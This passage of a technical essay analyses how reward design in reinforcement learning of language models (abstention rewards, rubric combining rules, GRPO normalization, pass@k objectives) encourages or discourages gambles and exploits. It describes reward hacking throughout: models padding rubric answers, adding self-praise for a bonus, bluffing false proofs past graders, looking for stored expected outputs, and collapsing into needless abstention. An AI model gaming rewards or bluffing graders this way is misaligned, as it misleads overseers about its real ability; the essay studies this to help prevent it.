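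*KARL* (2026) also reports early collapse into abstention with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If some rollouts on a question abstain and all the others are wrong, abstaining scores above the group's average and training reinforces it. Most groups on a hard problem look like this. If the model solves a problem once in 16 attempts, even a penalty of 0.07 for wrong answers makes abstaining the better policy. A penalty of 1 would therefore teach the model to abstain on many problems that developers select because the model can still learn from them.

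Che and colleagues acknowledge that two methods, TruthRL and TIAR, reduced hallucination without runaway refusal. Both use a penalty of 1, and their training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than refusing.

Other researchers change the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes it adjustable and includes competition mathematics in its training data. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, lowering the abstention reward from 0 to −0.5 lowers the threshold for answering from a 50% chance of success to 25%. *TIAR* (2026) varies the abstention reward with difficulty, from 1 (the same as for a correct answer) when all attempts at a question fail to −1 when all succeed. The threshold stays at 50%, but the incentives to abstain below it and answer above it are stronger.

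*Abstain-R1* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" gets a penalty of 1 and a wrong answer gets no penalty, so any guess is better than giving up. On an unanswerable question, abstaining gets a reward of 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation of what is missing. This discourages needless refusal and trains the model to judge whether a question has an answer, but doesn't train it to judge whether its own answer is likely to be right.

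### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model always answers, and it also gives a confidence $r$ between 0 and 1. With $Y = 1$ for a correct answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-r)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which is lowest on average when $r$ equals the true chance of being right. After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

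The weight $\alpha$ on correctness has to be greater than 1. Without the correctness term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence gets an average reward of 0.79, but it could get 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

With $\alpha = 2$, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The average Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model finished at 94% accuracy, with 98% of questions above the threshold. The questions were again factual, and the confidence came from a simple readout of the model's internal state before it answered. These experiments did not test whether the method works when a model states its confidence in words after a long derivation.

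This reward also brings back some convexity. If the confidence is accurate and $q$ is the chance of being right, the expected reward is

$$1 + (\alpha-1)\,q + q^2,$$

which is convex in $q$. Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and the model states its confidence after finishing. An honest derivation that leaves it 50% sure earns 1.75 on average. A guess that it can check, for instance by substituting a number into an equation, leaves it certain either way and earns $1 + 2p$, where $p$ is the chance that the guess works. The guess is then the better choice if it works more than 37.5% of the time. Checking a guess is a perfectly good way to solve an equation, but the same bonus would go to an exploit whose success the model can see for itself.

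## Rewards from rubrics

A rubric can give credit for the correct steps in a solution whose final answer is wrong. The rubric's criteria and weights define what counts as progress, and the rule that combines the judge's verdicts into one number determines whether the reward is convex in that progress. Two developers could therefore use the same rubric with different rules, so that one reward encourages gambling and the other discourages it.

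In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, based on reference answers. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria. One rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its essential criteria include using the correct formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. An optional criterion is explaining what one of the patient's test results means.

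In the weighted sum, essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a common mistake (a "pitfall") has a weight of 0.9. With the average mix of criteria in the medical set, a response that avoided every pitfall but met no other criteria would earn about 16% of the reward. Like Mistral's format reward, this credit doesn't change the break-even probability if every attempt earns it.

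People can also write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations for which clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also point out that exact match is a rubric with one criterion. With only one criterion, a weighted sum and a rule that requires every criterion give the same reward.

Most experiments on rubric training are in medicine, science and instruction following, so they are only indirect evidence about coding and math agents, though the arithmetic of the combining rules is the same in any subject.

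### Ten criteria under seven rules

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria with equal weights. The honest attempt always meets six. The gamble has a 30% chance of meeting all ten and otherwise meets two, so it meets 4.4 on average.

| Combining rule | Honest attempt | Gamble | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.44 | 50% |
| All ten required | 0 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Full reward for at least 7, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0% |
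| Full reward for at least 5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Square root of the share met | 0.77 | 0.61 | 59% |
| Cube of the share met | 0.22 | 0.31 | 21% |
| Share met divided by 0.7, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 80% |

A developer who sets a bar without knowing how many criteria the model usually meets could encourage or prevent gambling by accident, as the bars at 7 and 5 show.

Some published rewards combine partial credit with a bonus for a perfect response. In one version of their method, Dash and colleagues give 1 to a response that meets every criterion and $\beta$ times the share met to any other. For the example, the break-even probability is

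$$\frac{0.4\beta}{1-0.2\beta}.$$

It is 50% at $\beta = 1$ and 22% at $\beta = 0.5$. The 30% gamble becomes the better choice when $\beta$ falls below about 0.65.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), a project on questions about images, weights a right-or-wrong final answer by $\alpha$ and a rubric by $1-\alpha$. If only the successful gamble gets the final answer right, the reward follows the same formula with $\beta = 1-\alpha$. The gamble is then better when the final answer counts for more than about 35% of the reward.

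*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a rule between a weighted sum and a requirement to meet every criterion. It divides the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. If $s_i$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $i$ and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $G_k$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

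Suppose the ten criteria form one group of four and two groups of three. If the honest attempt completes both groups of three, it earns 0.6. If it instead meets two criteria in each group, it earns nothing. A failed gamble meets only two criteria, too few to complete any group, so it also earns nothing, and the gamble averages 0.3. The gamble breaks even at a 60% chance of success in the first case, higher than under the weighted sum, and at zero in the second. Whether grouping encourages gambles therefore depends on whether honest attempts usually complete some groups or leave them all slightly incomplete.

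### Vetoes, negative points and saturation

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe several alternatives to a weighted sum. One is a veto, which cancels the whole reward if a response fails a critical criterion. *CARE* (2026) writes it as

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \prod_j s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the response respects constraint $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The constraints describe known ways of exploiting the rubric.

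*CARE* says that this makes hacking "categorically unprofitable", but that is true only if the judge recognizes the exploit every time. Suppose an exploit meets all ten criteria 80% of the time and two otherwise, for an average weighted sum of 0.84. The honest attempt's 0.6 is better only if the veto catches more than 29% of exploit attempts. If the rubric requires all ten criteria, the honest attempt earns 0, and the exploit remains better unless the veto catches every attempt that meets all ten.

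A veto on exploits doesn't reduce the reward for a legitimate long shot, unless the judge mistakes it for an exploit. This is an advantage over changing the curve, which affects both exploits and long shots. But a veto on something that honest attempts often get wrong can encourage gambling. If the honest attempt in the table passes the veto with probability $v$, its average weighted sum falls to $0.6v$. A gamble that never triggers the veto still earns 0.44, so the gamble is better when $v$ is below 73%.

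The effect of negative points depends on whether the reward has a floor. The weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts points for bad behavior, divides by the total of the positive weights and raises any negative result to 0. Suppose a failed gamble in the example loses 5 points under an eleventh criterion, while the other attempts lose none. Its reward would be −0.3 without the floor, but the floor raises it to 0. The break-even probability increases from 50% to 60%, and a larger penalty can't raise it further.

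*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for avoiding a bad behavior and divides the score by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The honest attempt then earns 11/15, a successful gamble 1 and a failed gamble 2/15. The gamble breaks even at a 69% chance of success, and this threshold approaches 100% as the penalty grows.

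Neither version affects a gamble that fails without breaking a negative criterion. Negative points also don't always deter an exploit that succeeds. In the first version, an exploit that the judge recognizes and penalizes by 3 points still earns 0.7, more than the honest attempt. A veto would reduce its reward to 0.

Saturation means that further improvement adds less and less reward. The last row of the table applies this to the total reward, so meeting more than seven criteria adds nothing, and there is no reason to risk a response that already meets seven for a chance at ten. The cap doesn't discourage gambling when the honest attempt meets only two criteria, because a failed gamble would also meet two.

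Huang and colleagues apply saturation to each dimension separately. This discourages a model from collecting all its points on one dimension, but a successful gamble that improves every dimension can still earn a high reward. They also describe functions that amplify differences between high scores, which encourage gambling. The cube in the table is a simple example that lowers the break-even probability to 21%.

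In the team's early training runs, models quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The team examined responses with unusually high rewards, wrote another rubric describing the exploits it found, and used this rubric as a constraint in later runs. The team reports that training became more stable and could continue for longer. The new rubric covers only exploits that had already appeared, so it may miss a rare one that the model has not yet tried.

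### The same criteria combined differently

A weighted sum gives a model less reason to take risks, but it can encourage padding. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one requires the decisive step in a solution, which the model gets right 30% of the time. Trying that step adds 0.03 to the expected reward. If the model could use the same effort to meet an easy criterion every time, it would gain 0.1.

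*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this problem by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. It measured coverage, which is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. It also measured appropriateness, which is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. A language model judged both. The results below are averages of three runs, except for the untrained model.

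| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a failure condition | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
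| One all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. The model's responses became about four times as long, but limiting their length hardly helped. With nothing else changed, having the judge combine the criteria in groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and having it give one overall score recovered nearly 40%.

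The researchers also edited the untrained model's responses to see how the changes affected the rewards. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9 points. Under the weighted sum, a model can therefore gain by adding names and leaving out the main advice, with almost no risk.

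The all-or-nothing groups did better than the weighted sum, but partial credit within the rewritten groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The improvement therefore seems to come from judging related criteria together, and the convex jump in reward when the last criterion is met may not be necessary. Partial credit would help on hard problems by keeping the honest attempt's reward from falling to 0.

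The version in the last row comes close to requiring every criterion. It matched the other rewritten versions on appropriateness but had lower coverage, perhaps because in about two thirds of its groups every rollout received the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from in those groups. The experiment didn't measure whether any of these rewards led to more long shots.

The reward's shape is less obvious when a judge gives one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues had the judge read the whole rubric and rate the response from 1 to 10, which they found worked better than a weighted sum. If the judge gives a 3 to most responses that meet six criteria and a 10 to those that meet all ten, the reward is sharply convex even though nobody chose that curve. A developer could check the shape by having the judge rate responses that meet known numbers of criteria.

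The advantage of grouping was smaller in science, where many criteria require a particular derivation, as those in a math rubric might. Grouping the original criteria or judging them all at once recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. In creative writing, training on the weighted sum improved appropriateness by 16 points. Even in medicine, the best rubric-trained model remained 17 points below the untrained one.

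Dash and colleagues compared partial credit with a single pass-or-fail grade for the whole response. They trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points, then tested it on similar instructions that a program could check. The model scored 73.9% on this test before training.

| Judge during training | Share of checklist met | One pass-or-fail verdict |
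|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 85.6% |

Partial credit helped with the weaker judge and made little difference with the stronger one. Dash and colleagues attribute this to noise. A single verdict can have a variance of up to 0.25, but if a judge makes independent mistakes on $K$ criteria, the variance of the average verdict is at most $1/(4K)$, or 0.025 for ten criteria.

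The smaller judge accepted 48% of fully correct responses when it judged them as a whole, but recognized 87% of the requirements they met when it checked each requirement separately. The two scoring methods therefore differ in the judge's accuracy as well as in partial credit. To isolate the effect of all-or-nothing scoring, the researchers would have to use the same verdicts on individual requirements and reward only the responses that met them all.

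### Gambling on the judge

A persuasive response might convince the judge that it meets many criteria at once. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and an empty but confident solution gets credit for all of them 15% of the time and for none otherwise. Its average score is 0.15, while an honest attempt that reliably meets one criterion scores 0.1. On a hard problem, the best choice under a linear rubric can therefore still be a response that usually scores zero.

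As with unit tests that pass or fail together, correlated mistakes by the judge don't change the average weighted sum, but they can change the average reward under other rules. Suppose a response meets six of ten criteria, and the judge wrongly accepts each of the other four 20% of the time. The average weighted sum is 0.68 whether the mistakes are independent or always coincide. If the rule requires all ten criteria, the response earns full reward 0.16% of the time when the mistakes are independent and 20% of the time when they coincide.

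Mahmoud and colleagues measured how training affects these mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, they identified the criteria that its training judge newly counted as met. Three leading models from different companies then checked the same responses. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three rejected.

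| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was probably undeserved. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. The three judges can be wrong, but requiring all of them to agree makes the estimate of false credit conservative.

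In a third of the 53,447 mistakes, the judge accepted a response that met only some parts of a criterion. This is a potential weakness of grouping, because the judge gives one verdict on several requirements. A group described as all-or-nothing may in practice give full credit for partial work.

Even with the stronger judge, evaluators with a rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without one preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to failures that the rubrics didn't mention. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine but showed that the combining rule accounts for part of it. The two explanations are compatible, since no combining rule can penalize something the judge never checks.

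Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a flaw to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as certain words, a set format or self-praise. If the rubric score runs from 0 to 1, adding the feature increases the total reward whenever it lowers the rubric score by less than 0.5.

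Models exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. On an instruction-following dataset, exploitation became established at around update 116 when the bonus rewarded particular words, 301 when it rewarded formatting and 478 when it rewarded self-praise. In the HealthBench experiment, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after the same training with the self-praise bonus.

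The untrained model could already produce self-praise reliably. When Wang's team asked for it directly, 95% of the model's responses qualified. Self-praise was slow to take hold in training because, at first, the model rarely tried it or training reinforced it only weakly. Features that appeared more often in good responses early in training tended to take hold sooner, although this pattern comes from only six runs.

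*Rubric Dropout* (2026) monitors this kind of exploitation by comparing the training judge with a stronger judge from a different model family every 20 updates. It leaves out some criteria at random during training. When the criteria have equal weights, this doesn't change the average weighted sum for any response, so it can't change which strategy has the highest expected reward. Any benefit would have to come from its effect on the learning process.

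A model that judges its own work can become easier to satisfy. Dash and colleagues call the extreme case "always-yes collapse", where the judge accepts almost every criterion for every response. In a run without safeguards, the reward rose while the model's score on the instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 updates. A shorter run reached 77.0% with labeled examples to train the judge and a penalty for accepting items on responses that failed the checklist. Once a judge accepts everything, every exploit is certain to be rewarded, so no rule for combining the criteria can restore the incentive to solve the problem.

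### Grading proofs and reasoning

DeepSeek's three-level proof rubric gives half credit for a sound proof with minor gaps. If a model can reliably write such a proof, a risky approach that earns either full credit or 0 has to succeed more than half the time to earn more on average. If the model's honest proofs all have fundamental flaws, they earn 0 however much correct work they contain, so any approach with some chance of producing a complete proof earns more on average.

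The grader's accuracy also affects whether a model should admit a gap. Suppose the model can earn 0.5 by stating that one lemma is missing, or write a false proof of the lemma and earn 1 if the grader accepts it. If the grader gives 0 when it catches the false proof, bluffing earns more on average only if the grader misses the error more than half the time. If the grader treats the false proof as a minor error and gives 0.5, bluffing never earns less than admitting the gap.

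Shao and colleagues try to make bluffing less effective by training the grader and adding a second check on whether the flaws it reports are real. They also reward the proof-writing model for finding and fixing flaws in its own work. With extra computation for each problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result shows that graded proofs can be part of successful training, but it doesn't show how much the half credit contributed.

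Rubrics can also discourage guessing on problems with a known answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses criteria for each problem to penalize correct answers that come from flawed logic. This worked better than rewarding the final answer alone on four math benchmarks, and the gains were especially large when the evaluation also checked the reasoning.

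In the earlier example of a hard math problem, a full derivation gave the right answer 12% of the time and an unproved pattern 30% of the time. Suppose half the reward comes from the answer and half from a rubric for the reasoning. If the derivation meets 80% of the criteria and the pattern meets 20%, their expected rewards are 0.46 and 0.25, so the derivation becomes the better choice. The same rubric would also lower the reward for the polynomial shortcut in the circle puzzle, which gives the correct answer but doesn't prove its main assumption.

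## How the training algorithm changes the incentive to gamble

The break-even rule compares expected rewards, but GRPO doesn't train on a rollout's reward directly. It first compares the reward with those of the other rollouts on the same problem. The result is the rollout's *advantage*, for which *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_N) + \epsilon}.$$

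$N$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $\bar{R}$ is their mean reward, std is the standard deviation of their rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The further an advantage is from zero, the more strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that rollout.

### What normalization discards

If one of 16 rollouts passes every test and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The success then has an advantage of 3.87, and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. The advantages would be the same if the other 15 rollouts had each earned 0.6 under a pass-rate reward, because the gap between success and failure would shrink from 1 to 0.4 and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

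The choice of reward still matters under GRPO, because a failed gamble often scores less than an unfinished honest attempt, and normalization keeps that ordering. For example, a group might contain eight honest rollouts and eight gambles, in which one gamble passes every test and the other seven pass none.

| Advantage | Honest rollouts earn 0 | Honest rollouts earn 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each honest rollout | −0.26 | +0.71 |
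| The successful gamble | +3.87 | +1.91 |
| Each failed gamble | −0.26 | −1.09 |
| Average of the eight gambles | +0.26 | −0.71 |

Training on this group encourages gambling if the honest rollouts earn 0 and discourages it if they earn 0.6. This agrees with the break-even rule, since the gambles succeeded 12.5% of the time, which is more than 0% and less than 60%.

Even in the right-hand column, the successful gamble has the highest advantage of all 16 rollouts, so training still reinforces whatever distinguished it from the seven failures. If that was looking for the expected outputs in a particular folder, the model may learn to gamble less often but to look in that folder when it does.

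*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) derives the average advantage of one way of reasoning over another when the reward is right or wrong. Suppose the model uses one approach with probability $c$ and another the rest of the time, and they succeed with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In a large group, the average advantage of the first approach is

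$$\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The paper assumes that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, and concludes that GRPO reinforces correct reasoning. On a hard problem with an exploit, the same formula can favor the exploit. In the earlier coding example, the gamble succeeds 5% of the time and the honest attempt 0.2%. If the model gambles on half its attempts, the gambles have an average advantage of about +0.15.

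With graded rewards, normalization can change the break-even probability when gambles are rare. Suppose 15 honest rollouts each earn 0.6 and one rollout gambles. The gamble's advantage is +3.87 if it succeeds and −3.87 if it fails, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between its reward and the others. Training favors the gamble on average if it succeeds more than 50% of the time, although the break-even rule requires 60%.

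For any honest score strictly between 0 and 1, training on average reinforces a lone gamble if it works more than 50% of the time and discourages it if it works less often. If the honest rollouts all earned 0.9, training would reinforce a gamble that works 60% of the time, even though its average score is a third lower. If they all earned 0.1, training would discourage a gamble that works 40% of the time, even though its average score is four times as high.

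This distortion is smaller when the honest scores vary. If they average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is about 54%. The distortion also shrinks in large groups that contain many gambles, because the result of any one gamble hardly changes the standard deviation. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its threshold stays at 60%.

### Hard problems count for more

Suppose GRPO trains a model on a right-or-wrong reward, and let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a problem. In a very large group, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

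To update the model, GRPO multiplies each advantage by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in which the weights would have to change to make that rollout more likely. The average of this direction over all rollouts is zero, and its average weighted by the reward is $\nabla_\theta p$, the direction that raises the success rate. The average update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right).$$

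Davis and Recht (2025) conclude in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO in this idealized form maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the problems, whereas plain reinforcement learning maximizes the average of $p$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026) derive the same objective in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, leaving out the KL penalty and a clipping rule that limits how far training can move the model on one batch of rollouts.

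The arcsine curve is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a problem's success rate from 1% to 2% adds about four times as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 51%. But the curve always rises with $p$, so on a single problem the strategy with the higher success rate has the higher objective value. Davis and Recht make this point for every increasing function of $p$ and show that, with a finite group, the average update still points towards a higher success rate.

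They see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other increasing function, to the plain success rate, because a flexible enough model would end up solving every problem with certainty under all of them.

Real models aren't that flexible, and a habit learned on one problem can spread to others. Suppose half the problems are hard and half are easy, and the model starts searching for a stored solution before it tries to write one. This raises its success rate on hard problems from 0.2% to 5%, but wastes effort on easy ones and lowers its success rate there from 80% to 74%. The average reward drops from 0.401 to 0.395, so plain reinforcement learning would discourage the habit. But GRPO would encourage it, because the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rises from 1.15 to 1.26. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups leads to the same conclusion with 16 rollouts, although the margin is smaller.

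GRPO doesn't change which strategy is best on one problem, but it can change which habit is best across a set of problems. This matters if models learn general habits, as Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention experiment suggests they sometimes do.

### Training for the best of several attempts

Some developers change the objective on purpose. A user who can check answers may draw several and keep the best one, so it can make sense to train the model for that use. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

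$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For graded rewards, the equivalent is max@$k$, the average of the highest reward among $k$ attempts.

*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes these measures as risk-seeking and gives an example. One policy always earns 6. Another averages 5, but the better of two attempts averages 7.5, as it would if each attempt were equally likely to earn 0 or 10. The steady policy scores higher under ordinary training, while the erratic one scores higher under max@2.

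Exponential utility, the risk-seeking objective from the first section, also gives extra weight to high rewards. The next table applies both kinds of objective to the coding problem with a pass-rate reward, where the honest attempt always earns 0.6 and a failed gamble earns nothing.

| Training objective | Break-even probability of the gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected reward | 60% |
| Max@2 | 37% |
| Max@8 | 11% |
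| Max@32 | 3% |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 2$ | 36% |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 4$ | 19% |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 8$ | 4% |

A developer could therefore choose the pass-rate reward to discourage gambling and then bring the incentive back through the training objective.

The table understates the effect of max@$k$ because it only compares a policy that always gambles with one that never does. A gamble that works 5% of the time is well below the 11% threshold for max@8. The best of eight honest attempts scores 0.6, while the best of eight gambles scores about 0.34 on average. But if a model gambles on about 63% of its attempts, its best score averages 0.68. One honest attempt is enough to secure the 0.6, so the model loses little by gambling on the others.

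Under the all-tests-pass reward, none of these objectives changes the break-even probability on a single problem, just as an agent's taste for risk made no difference when only two rewards were possible. As with GRPO, they only change how much weight each problem gets. The next table shows how much a small increase in a problem's success rate adds to each objective, relative to what it adds to expected reward.

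| Objective | $p=1\%$ | $p=10\%$ | $p=50\%$ | $p=90\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large group | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | Almost 0 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta=2$ | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

Pass@8 puts almost no weight on problems that the model solves half the time, because eight attempts would almost certainly include a success. Zhang and colleagues defend this as efficient, since training can focus on problems the model can't yet solve. Those are also the problems on which a gamble is most likely to beat an honest attempt, so pass@$k$ would strengthen a general habit of gambling more than GRPO's arcsine objective does.

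The incentive to gamble also depends on how a developer implements pass@$k$. The simplest method gives all $k$ rollouts in a group the reward of the best one, so a failed gamble gets full credit whenever an honest rollout in its group succeeds. Zhang and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and their method, RSPO, avoids it by calculating how much each rollout adds to the expected best score.

### Do risk-seeking objectives train better models?

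In Zhang's experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, RSPO outperformed the simple method on five math benchmarks. It tended to do best when the training $k$ matched the testing $k$. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for example, training with $k=1$ gave the highest pass@1 and training with $k=8$ gave the highest pass@8. The simple method got worse as $k$ increased, as one would expect if it rewarded more hitchhikers (wrong answers credited because another answer in the group was correct).

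In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied pass@$k$ training to models that had already gone through ordinary training. They report that this raised pass@$k$ without lowering pass@1. After a further period of ordinary training, their 7B model scored higher than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of logic puzzles.

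*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* reports similar gains for RS-GRPO, which replaces GRPO's advantage with

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}} - 1\right).$$

The paper's method raised pass@32 by about 4 percentage points over GRPO on average across six math benchmarks. Pass@1 rose by about 2 points on three of the models and stayed roughly level on the others. The paper recommends $\beta = 2$.

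The gain in pass@32 came mostly from problems that the GRPO model never solved. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the success rate rose from zero to as much as 40% on 8% of problems, while 3% moved the other way. Performance on easy problems dropped slightly, since 3% fell from a perfect success rate to between 60% and 100%, and only 1% did the reverse.

These results don't show that seeking risk within a problem is useful. The main experiments for RSPO and RS-GRPO score math answers as right or wrong, so the strategy with the highest success rate on a problem is still the best one under the objective. The gains probably come from putting extra weight on hard problems and keeping the model's answers varied. RS-GRPO also omits standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the GRPO runs in the comparison omitted it too, ordinary normalization might have produced some of the same gains. When one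 of 16 rollouts succeeds, its advantage is 0.94 under GRPO without the division, 2.14 under RS-GRPO at $\beta=2$ and 3.87 under standard GRPO.

The methods also don't rank consistently. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) reports that its version of pass@$k$ training gets models learning again on difficult tasks where ordinary training stalls. But in the RS-GRPO paper's test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same method scored below GRPO on both pass@1 (16.7% against 21.4%) and pass@32 (36.6% against 37.5%). The RS-GRPO paper attributes the lower scores to the method's advantages, which are always positive and so never push the model away from a wrong answer.

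Walder and Karkhanis also change $k$ gradually during training, which they say improves both measures. With a pass-rate reward, lowering $k$ from 8 to 1 would raise the break-even probability in the coding example from 11% to 60%, so later training would discourage a gambling habit learned early.

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that developers should use pass@$k$ to diagnose a model and not to train it. For a right-or-wrong reward, the gradient is

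$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p.$$

The pass@$k$ gradient for a given problem is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a positive number, so it points in the same direction. When the model's probability $p$ of solving the problem is close to zero, the multiplier is close to $k$, but the model will usually sample no successes, leaving no gradient to multiply. When $p$ is close to 1, the multiplier approaches zero.

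Yu's argument undercuts one common explanation of why pass@$k$ training works. Chen and colleagues suggest that a smart policy would produce $k$ different solutions to cover more possibilities. But if the attempts are independent draws from one policy, pass@$k$ on a problem depends only on $p$, so variety that doesn't raise $p$ doesn't improve pass@$k$. Yu's argument is weaker as a case against using the objective at all, because the multiplier varies between problems and so changes the overall direction of training. The reported gains suggest that this can help. The argument also doesn't cover max@$k$ with graded rewards, which can reverse the ranking of two strategies on the same problem.

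### Whether training finds a rare gamble

A gamble can have the highest expected reward and still never become common, because training can only reinforce what the model tries. Suppose the model gambles on 1% of its rollouts on a hard problem, and 5% of those gambles succeed. Then only about one in 125 groups of 16 rollouts contains a successful gamble. If 0.2% of honest attempts succeed, about one in 32 groups contains an honest success, because the model makes so many more honest attempts.

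Yu proves a related result for a model that produces one kind of correct solution but hardly ever another. If the probability of the rare kind is below $\varepsilon$, a group of $k$ rollouts contains an example of it with probability at most about $k\varepsilon$. Meanwhile, training reinforces the other kind, which makes the rare kind even rarer.

The RS-GRPO paper demonstrates the problem using 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action has a reward of 1, another has a reward of 0.6, and the policy starts concentrated around the latter. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6. Training with exponential utility reached the best action when $\beta$ was at least 4. The paper also proves that a very large $\beta$ slows learning.

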